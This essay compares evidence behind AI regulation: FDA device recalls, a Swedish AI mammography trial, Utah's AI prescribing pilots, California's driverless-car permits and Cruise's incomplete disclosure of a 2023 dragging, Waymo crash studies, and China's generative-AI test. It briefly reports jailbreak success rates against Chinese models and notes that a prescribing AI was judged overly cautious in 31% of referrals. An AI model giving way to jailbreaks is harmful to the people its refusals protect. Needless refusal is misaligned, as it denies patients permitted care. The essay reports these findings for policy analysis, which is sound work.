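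The definition of a clinical study also matters. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which examined the same number of devices, found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported study. Only four of those 13 reports detailed the study's design, and only one gave separate information about men and women.

### What a recall can mean

In the United States, recalls include repairs, so a software recall may be only a patch. It can mean that the FDA's review missed a fault, or that monitoring after release caught one. If a program misreads images from a common brand of scanner, a better test before clearance would have found the error. If it crashes after a hospital updates its operating system two years later, no test could reasonably have caught the problem, and the recall shows that post-market monitoring worked.

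The cluster of recalls in the first year suggests missed faults, since many of the faults were presumably there from the start. But some problems appear only when people begin to use a device, so running the program on stored scans cannot reveal them. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, such as staff not using the software as the manufacturer expected.

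Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices studied by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recall events and nearly 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch devices too early. A simpler explanation is that they sell far more units, so more hospitals can notice and report faults. A device with no recalls may therefore be very good or may just have few users.

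Less reassuringly, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved at the end of the study, 20 of them after more than three years, though some may have been waiting only for paperwork. Neither study counted injured patients, so the recall data are weak evidence for or against harm.

### What a randomised trial of mammography adds

A trial in Sweden measured much more directly how clinics' use of AI affects patients. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software sorted the mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. The software was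 Transpara version 1.7.0, according to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This is a tougher measure than the number of cancers detected by screening, because a program could detect more by flagging growths that would never have caused harm.

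There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That is 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to judge the AI procedure no worse than the standard one if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that criterion.

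Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a significant difference. False alarms were equally common in both groups, affecting 1.5% of women without cancer. Radiologists also had less reading to do in the AI group.

Based on these percentages and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, numbered about 82 with AI and 93 without. Radiologists using AI therefore found some 80 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, perhaps at a worse stage. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case those women had treatment they did not need. The trial did not measure deaths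 from breast cancer, so it cannot show how much earlier detection helped patients.

Even with that uncertainty, the trial provides evidence that a 510(k) review, which compares one program with another, does not. It compared women whose clinics used the program with women whose clinics did not. Because the groups were assigned at random, differences in age or equipment should affect both about equally. The trial also tested the software and the radiologists together, so its results would have reflected any cancers that the program failed to mark and radiologists overlooked because they trusted it too much.

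The result is still specific to one version of one product in Sweden. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the benefit of replacing some double readings does not carry over directly. Almost five years also passed between the first enrolment and publication, and a company could have retrained its software many times in that period.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

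Utah is trying to gather evidence faster by letting AI products treat patients under supervision that loosens in stages, much like the staged permits for driverless cars. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In the autumn of 2026 it began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose app issues first prescriptions for acne to adults without an office visit. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

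ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription in advance. For the next 500, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. In the third stage, a physician reviews only a weekly sample. The pilot ends in October 2027. It applies safety by design by limiting the app to topical treatments approved in advance and excluding severe acne.

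The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a tool ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check its work, and that a company that misses a benchmark does not advance. Patient numbers alone are not supposed to be enough. The company may propose benchmarks, but the state must approve them and publishes its agreement with the company. Companies file monthly reports, and every prescription is issued under a physician's licence.

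In an earlier pilot in Utah, the company Doctronic began using AI around the start of 2026 to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed 91% of the time. When a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two had approved the renewal in 97%. The system referred the other 28% of requests to a human, and physicians thought it overly cautious in 31% of those.

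These results are encouraging but limited. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent review. Agreement between a physician and the program also does not measure patient outcomes, and both can make the same mistake, especially if the physician sees the program's answer first. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

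Small numbers also make rare harms hard to see. If a prescribing error seriously injured one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no injury among the first 100 patients:

(1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.90

With 250 patients the chance would still be 78%. This may be tolerable for acne creams, which rarely do lasting damage, but it is more worrying for a pilot that covers nearly 200 drugs. Doctronic was originally due to move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, so a drug that few people take might hardly have been prescribed by then. Utah later changed the threshold to 250 for each group of medicines and removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat.

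The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It argued that each prescription renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice side effects or stop a drug that no longer works, and complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. The state kept the pilot going, but the Utah Department of Commerce promised in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) to involve the board more, and the state and the board now have a joint working group.

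Utah's permission also leaves open whether Nolla's app needs FDA review, which it may if it is legally a medical device. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The Utah office says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority, but that doesn't resolve the question.

### Lighter or stricter review

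The FDA moved towards lighter review in January 2026, when it revised its guidance on two kinds of low-risk product. The first is decision support software, which gives doctors recommendations about a patient. Under a 2016 law, it falls outside device regulation if it does not analyse images and lets the doctor check the basis of its advice. The second is general wellness products, such as fitness trackers, which fall outside regulation if they pose little risk and their makers do not claim to diagnose or treat disease. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports that the agency will no longer enforce its rules against some prediction software and will exempt some wearables that take measurements without piercing the skin. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) notes that the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical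 evaluation of medical software the day after the revision.

Then-commissioner Martin Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document mentions AI specifically and that the FDA did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. As in the EU, a company can sometimes escape the stricter rules by rewording its advertising.

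Generative AI is harder to fit into the existing routes. A chatbot that answers any medical question has no obvious predicate, and no fixed set of scans can test it. In August 2026 the FDA asked for ideas in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper that is not guidance and proposes no policy change. The paper outlines a way to rate risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. An acne app that prescribes on its own would score high on independence and low on seriousness. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* adds that companies might first test a device against benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

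*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The Swedish trial gives this argument some support. If AI does help radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, every year of delay harms women whose cancers could have been found sooner. Requiring a trial of that size for each new version would also be unworkable, and most cleared devices have never been recalled.

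Those who want stricter review can answer that a low number of recalls is weak evidence of safety, because so few studies measure what happens to patients. A hospital may reasonably assume that a cleared program has been tested on patients, but often nobody has reported such a test. Lee and colleagues propose either requiring a test on new patients before clearance or granting clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data.

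The second proposal seems better for moderate-risk software. It would get useful products to patients early, as Utah is trying to do, and a company that didn't produce the evidence would lose its clearance. The deadline would be hard to choose. A three-year clearance would have expired before the Swedish researchers published their results, so the FDA would have to accept smaller trials or good hospital records, and say in advance what result would be good enough.

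## Driverless cars: staged permits and compulsory crash reports

California lets companies put driverless cars on public roads in stages, each with less human supervision than the last. A separate federal order requires the companies to report crashes, and California, New York and the EU have since adapted that requirement for AI models. Because of the permits and reports, researchers know more about how driverless cars affect people than about the effects of most other uses of AI. Regulators also have a well-documented case of a company that told them too little.

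### California's stages

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides who may carry passengers. The table combines the DMV's current requirements for ordinary cars, from *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, with the CPUC's requirements, from *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

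| Stage | What the company must show | Passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Trials under controlled conditions, $5 million of cover for damages, a safety case | Free rides only |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, a constant link to remote staff, a plan for dealing with police and fire crews | Free rides only |
| Deployment | 50,000 test miles at this level of automation, an updated safety case, data on crashes, hard braking and stranded cars | Fares, with a separate CPUC permit |

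A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk of death or injury. The company must also define the roads, weather and hours the car is designed for. To add a new type of road later, it needs an amended permit, which requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. For driverless passenger service, the CPUC also requires a plan for keeping passengers safe.

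The DMV adopted these requirements in April 2026 as part of regulations it described in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) as the most comprehensive in the country. The companies discussed below first got their permits under an earlier version of the regulations. The basic standard for deployment is still "unreasonable risk", and the DMV sets no maximum crash rate.

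The required mileage is enough to expose a very bad system but not to prove that a system is good. In a benchmark that researchers later used to judge Waymo's cars, human drivers had about 2.8 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. At that rate, a car has an 87% chance of driving 50,000 miles without such a crash. A car four times as dangerous would still have a 57% chance. The DMV therefore has to rely heavily on the safety case that each company writes for itself.

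### The federal order to report crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, does not approve automated driving systems before companies use them. In June 2021 it instead ordered 108 companies to report crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA amends standing general order on automated vehicle crash reporting* (2021). The order covers both driverless systems and driver assistance that steers and brakes while a person supervises. It applies to crashes in which the system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds. Companies originally had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update after ten days.

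NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, moved the reports to a new online form and left the duties essentially unchanged (NHTSA, 2021). A second followed in 2023. The third kept the order's structure and eased some of the duties, despite speculation early in 2025 that the new administration would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Since 16 June 2025, companies have had five days to report serious crashes and have not had to report minor ones with less than $1,000 of property damage. California's rules require reports to the June 2025 standard even if NHTSA withdraws its order.

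Dropping the smallest crashes saves paperwork, but a company's total can then fall without its cars becoming safer. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, so the totals can count it more than once. The order also does not collect data on miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate unless the company or a state supplies the mileage.

### Cruise in October 2023

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC allowed two companies to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco: Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. On the night of 2 October, a hit-and-run driver's car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging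 her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met the DMV and other authorities the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise replied that it had played the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself" but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. Senior staff knew about the dragging by the time of the meetings and did not bring it up. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

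The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended the company's passenger service the same day. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision.

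Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to the CPUC and $1.5 million to NHTSA, plus a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. The woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million, several times the three penalties combined. Losing the permits probably cost even more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending billions of dollars on it.

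Cruise's testing had missed the fault in the pull-over manoeuvre. In the recall, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one per 10 million miles, a 50,000-mile test would have had only a 0.5% chance of encountering one. Engineers could have found the fault more easily by simulating what the car would do with a person underneath it. The manoeuvre was a safety feature, meant to clear the road after a crash. California still asks companies how a car would move out of traffic, where practicable, if its driving system failed.

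Better disclosure could have protected others sooner, though it could not have prevented the woman's injuries. Cruise's cars stayed on the road for 22 days after the collision. The DMV did not have the full video until about halfway through that period, and it took the rest of the period to act. The current rules let the DMV demand camera footage and require companies to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. They do not explicitly require companies to store data from afterwards, which is when the Cruise car dragged the woman.

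### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Two studies by Kusano and colleagues, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and the second 56.7 million, up to January 2025. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises both.

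The researchers calculated Waymo's crash rate by dividing the crashes in the federal reports by the mileage that Waymo published. They calculated the human rate from police records and traffic data for similar vehicles and roads in the same areas. In the first study, Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than human drivers, and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury.

The second study was large enough to separate eleven types of crash. The greatest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections:

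| Intersection crashes between vehicles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| With an airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less common, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82% less common. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death were about 85% less common. That reduction was also statistically significant, but it is based on so few crashes that the true reduction could be much smaller.

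The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo made a different comparison, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers in the same postcodes. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The 92% figure is based on two injury claims, where about 26 would have been expected. If 26 is taken as exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 72% to 99%.

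Waymo's own, more recent figures are close to the peer-reviewed results. In November 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), so the advantage does not seem to have shrunk as the fleet grew.

### Objections to the comparisons

One objection is that Waymo chooses easy roads and good weather. The researchers largely addressed this by comparing similar roads in the same areas, and Swiss Re by matching postcodes. But until January 2025 almost all of Waymo's passenger trips were on ordinary streets in a few mostly warm cities, so the studies provide little evidence about safety on freeways or in snow.

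Another concerns human crashes that never reach the police. Waymo must report even fairly small collisions, while two drivers who scrape bumpers may just exchange phone numbers. This difference would make Waymo look worse than it is, so the researchers adjusted the human rate upwards. Too large an adjustment would flatter Waymo, but the effect is limited. If the researchers had assumed that a third of human injury crashes went unrecorded when in fact all were recorded, an 80% reduction would become 70%. Airbag deployments, which are harder to hide than scrapes, also fell by a similar amount.

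The comparison also depends on which human drivers the researchers choose. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted people, but a robotaxi often replaces a professional driver. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco as one benchmark and still found a lower crash rate for Waymo, over about a million driverless miles.

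The weakest point of this evidence is probably its lack of independence, because Waymo employees wrote most of the crash studies and the company supplies the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types, such as the share that happen at intersections. This method cannot give a crash rate, but its results are consistent with Waymo's. Regulators could help by publishing audited mileage for every company, so that outsiders could repeat the full crash-rate calculation.

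### How many miles it takes to show fewer deaths

None of these studies can show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people, because deaths are too rare. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) noted that minor collisions happen far more often than severe ones, so researchers need fewer miles to measure them. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To claim a lower rate with 95% confidence, a company must drive enough miles that a fleet with the human rate would have had at most a 5% chance of causing as few deaths.

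If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of driving n miles without one is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−n / 100,000,000)

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

n = −ln(0.05) × 100,000,000 ≈ 300,000,000 miles

A company therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, did this calculation in 2016 with a slightly higher human death rate and got 275 million. At 200 million miles, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 14% chance of a clean record. Each death raises the requirement:

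| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |

The test is also hard for a safe company to pass. A fleet with a death rate 80% below that of human drivers would have only a 55% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death.

The death count depends on which crashes are included. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death rate for human drivers includes people killed in crashes that someone else caused, so leaving this death out would bias the comparison. The human rate on city streets may also differ from the national average. And Waymo updates its software regularly, so some of the miles were driven by versions no longer in use. Rare failures also make chatbots hard to test, because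 a few thousand trial conversations can miss a fault that affects many people once millions use the product.

### The school-bus recall and the freeway ban

Driverless cars can drive dangerously even if they rarely crash. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo reported no collisions. It updated its software by 17 November and then filed a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

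The update does not seem to have solved the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the new software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Because the fleet also grew, more incidents do not necessarily mean a higher rate per mile, but a working fix should have prevented most of them.

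Waymo's problems with freeway construction zones followed a similar pattern. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars had entered closed work zones. It later resumed the rides, but on 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

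On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. The ban covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101, and it suspended freeway rides in other states too. It can still test on California freeways with a safety driver, so it is in effect back at the first permit stage for those roads.

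Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day, once because they entered closed freeway lanes and once because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still developing a fix for the closed-lane problem when it filed that recall, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

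Crash reports are a poor way to find such faults, because a car can illegally pass a school bus without crashing. In Austin, the school district found many of the violations through cameras on its buses. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. These notices should reveal some dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt, but only if an officer sees it.

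### Whether the rules or the company deserve the credit

Waymo probably deserves most of the credit for its low crash rate. The best evidence is that Cruise drove in the same city under the same permit system and did much worse. Chen and Shladover found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed significantly more often per mile than human drivers. Their data covered only about 750,000 driverless miles and included minor collisions, but a permit did not guarantee a safe car.

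The rules did help in other ways. California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road, and three years later it restricted Waymo on freeways without stopping its service on ordinary streets. The federal crash reports made it possible to compare Waymo with human drivers. They may also have made Waymo more careful, since it knew outsiders would count its crashes, though nobody has measured that effect.

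Comparing states would not easily answer the question. Waymo also operates in Arizona, which requires much less of a company before it can start, but improvements Waymo makes to satisfy California can also benefit its passengers in Phoenix. Researchers would need data from companies that had never applied for a Californian permit, and those companies might differ from Waymo in many other ways.

California could strengthen its permits by adding a limit on crash rates after deployment. Proving a lower death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles, but injury crashes are common enough to measure much sooner. If a company's true injury crash rate were 80% below the human benchmark, it would have about a 90% chance of showing within three million miles, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower than that of human drivers. The DMV could keep each new fleet small until it passed that test. The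 limit would miss faults like those with the school buses, so the DMV would still need the police notices.

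## China's generative AI services: a compulsory test with pass marks

China sets numerical pass marks for generative AI, whereas California sets no maximum crash rate for driverless cars and the EU AI Act leaves most makers to choose their own thresholds. Companies must assess a chatbot or image generator before offering it to the public in China, and since February 2024 a technical standard has fixed the number of test questions and the share of bad answers a model may give. The standard counts an invasion of privacy and an insult to the state's image as the same kind of failure, so passing is weak evidence of how well a model protects its users.

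### How a service gets approval

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies that only do research or use a model internally are exempt. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase that could cover almost any popular chatbot.

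The company runs the assessment itself or hires an outside firm. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) explains the procedure. It is the first version of the technical standard from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The company marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence. If it did the work in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report. The company then submits the report with its filing to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

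Officials also question the model themselves. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) describes reviews of start-ups and large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. According to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, many of the questions concern politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, and officials also look at the training data and safety processes.

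The Measures call this step a filing and list no grounds for refusing one, but in practice it works like a licence. Most models need the CAC's approval before release, according to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. A company that misses some requirements may explain what it has done so far and how it plans to comply, but TC260 did not specify how many it can miss. Officials therefore have a lot of discretion, even though the pass marks are public.

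An app that calls a model someone else has filed needs only a simpler registration with the local internet office. After launch, the authorities can inspect a service and suspend it if the company refuses to correct a violation. They can also have foreign services blocked. Foreign companies must also file to operate in China. In November 2026, Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) linked to news that Apple had completed a filing for its AI features on tablets and laptops.

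### The 31 risks and the pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), followed on 1 November 2025 and kept the main numbers of the first version. It lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or obscenity | 50 |
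| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The company must write at least 2,000 such questions and update them monthly. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The tester then draws random samples and compares the results with these pass marks:

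| What the tester checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% free of illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of such content |
| Answers, by hand and again with software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
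| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a general chatbot has to discuss Chinese politics acceptably rather than avoid it.

Only the 90% figure for answers is in the main text of the national standard. The other figures in the table are in an annex marked "for reference", which gives officials some room to accept a different method.

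### What a passing model may get wrong

A model can give 100 bad answers to the 1,000 sampled questions and still pass. If it answered a million questions a day and failed at the same rate, it would produce:

1,000,000 × 10% = 100,000 bad answers a day

This would happen only if users asked the same sort of questions as the testers, who deliberately ask about the 31 risks. Most people want help with an email or a recipe. If one question in 100 resembled the test, the number would be:

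1,000,000 × 1% × 10% = 1,000 bad answers a day

The standard measures what the model produces before filtering, so filters would stop some of these bad answers. But many services handle far more than a million questions. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports 746 million calls a day for the city's leading AI companies. On the same assumptions, that would mean 746,000 bad answers a day.

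The overall average can also hide a serious weakness. Only 20 of the 2,000 questions need to be about endangering someone's physical or mental health. A model that gave a dangerous answer to all 20 would lose about one percentage point and could easily pass. The minimums for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870 and may prefer easy ones. A separate pass mark for each risk would solve this.

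Luck also affects whether a model passes. A model that gives bad answers 11% of the time has about a 17% chance of passing a single check of 1,000 questions drawn from a large question bank. Neither version of the standard limits how often a company may repeat the test, and the chance of passing at least once in five attempts would be about 60%.

### Filings and enforcement

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services nationally and registered another 955 apps locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the totals at the end of 2025 at 748 and 435. Companies filed more services in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Providers must show the name and filing number of the model they use, so users can check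 whether a service has gone through the process.

Some companies skip the test. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against AI misuse whose first targets included unfiled models. By July, officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products and removed nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Huawei's app store started checking that generative AI apps had been filed. In the second phase, which focused on fake news, impersonation and harm to children, officials removed 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with more than 2,400 sites and apps (Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026)).

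Penalties can be mild. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes a company in Jiangsu whose two websites relayed users' questions to several large models without a security assessment. The company received a warning and an order to correct the problem. Officials ordered a company in Sichuan to take its chatbot and image generator offline, but it had also failed to label AI-generated content.

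### How Chinese models do in other people's tests

Outside testers have found large differences between models from companies that must file their public services. The testers do not establish that they tested the filed versions, so their results are only indirect evidence about the official test.

*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports how often Chinese models gave harmful answers to a set of Chinese test questions. Alibaba's QwQ-32B did so in 26.6% of cases on average. In a harder version with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, QwQ-32B's failure rate exceeded 85% in nine risk categories, while Tencent's Hunyuan averaged 1.9%. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang et al., 2025) used multiple-choice questions on five groups of risks that match the standard's. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the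 risky content 71% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B 91%. These scores may overstate how safe both models are, because recognising a risk is easier than avoiding it in a conversation.

CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, assessed the coding safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025 and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT publishes most of its results without naming the models, so users cannot avoid the worst ones.

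NIST, a US government agency, found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The testers ran downloaded copies of the models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service did not affect the result. NIST has an interest in the competition between the US and China, but a gap that large is hard to explain by bias, and almost everyone would want a model to refuse such requests.

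### Protecting users and controlling speech

Several of the 31 risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, would fit into a safety test in any country, but others are threats to the state. The company must write at least 50 questions about endangering national security or harming the national image, compared with 20 about endangering a person's health. The balance may be even more political in practice. The Wall Street Journal reported that companies had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models would refuse, and that about half of these concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

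Researchers can separate the two purposes by changing only the political part of a request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. The Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. General caution would not easily explain these results. The experiments cannot show that the filing rules caused them, because Chinese models also differ in their training data and design.

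The strictest models in that study were not the hardest to trick, so a high refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. A model can also lose political restrictions without becoming dangerous. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), researchers altered Chinese models to refuse fewer political questions. The best method kept 99% of the safety performance on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. China could therefore publish separate scores for user protection and political content, and could probably drop the political part of the test without weakening the rest.

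### For and against a compulsory gate

The best argument for the Chinese system is that every provider has to test, including small companies that would never volunteer, whereas government testing of frontier models in the United States and Britain is voluntary. The system was also quick to set up. TC260 published pass marks about six months after the Measures took effect, while most of the EU's standards for high-risk systems are still unfinished. Even if the pass marks are imperfect, companies know what they have to meet and critics can challenge specific numbers.

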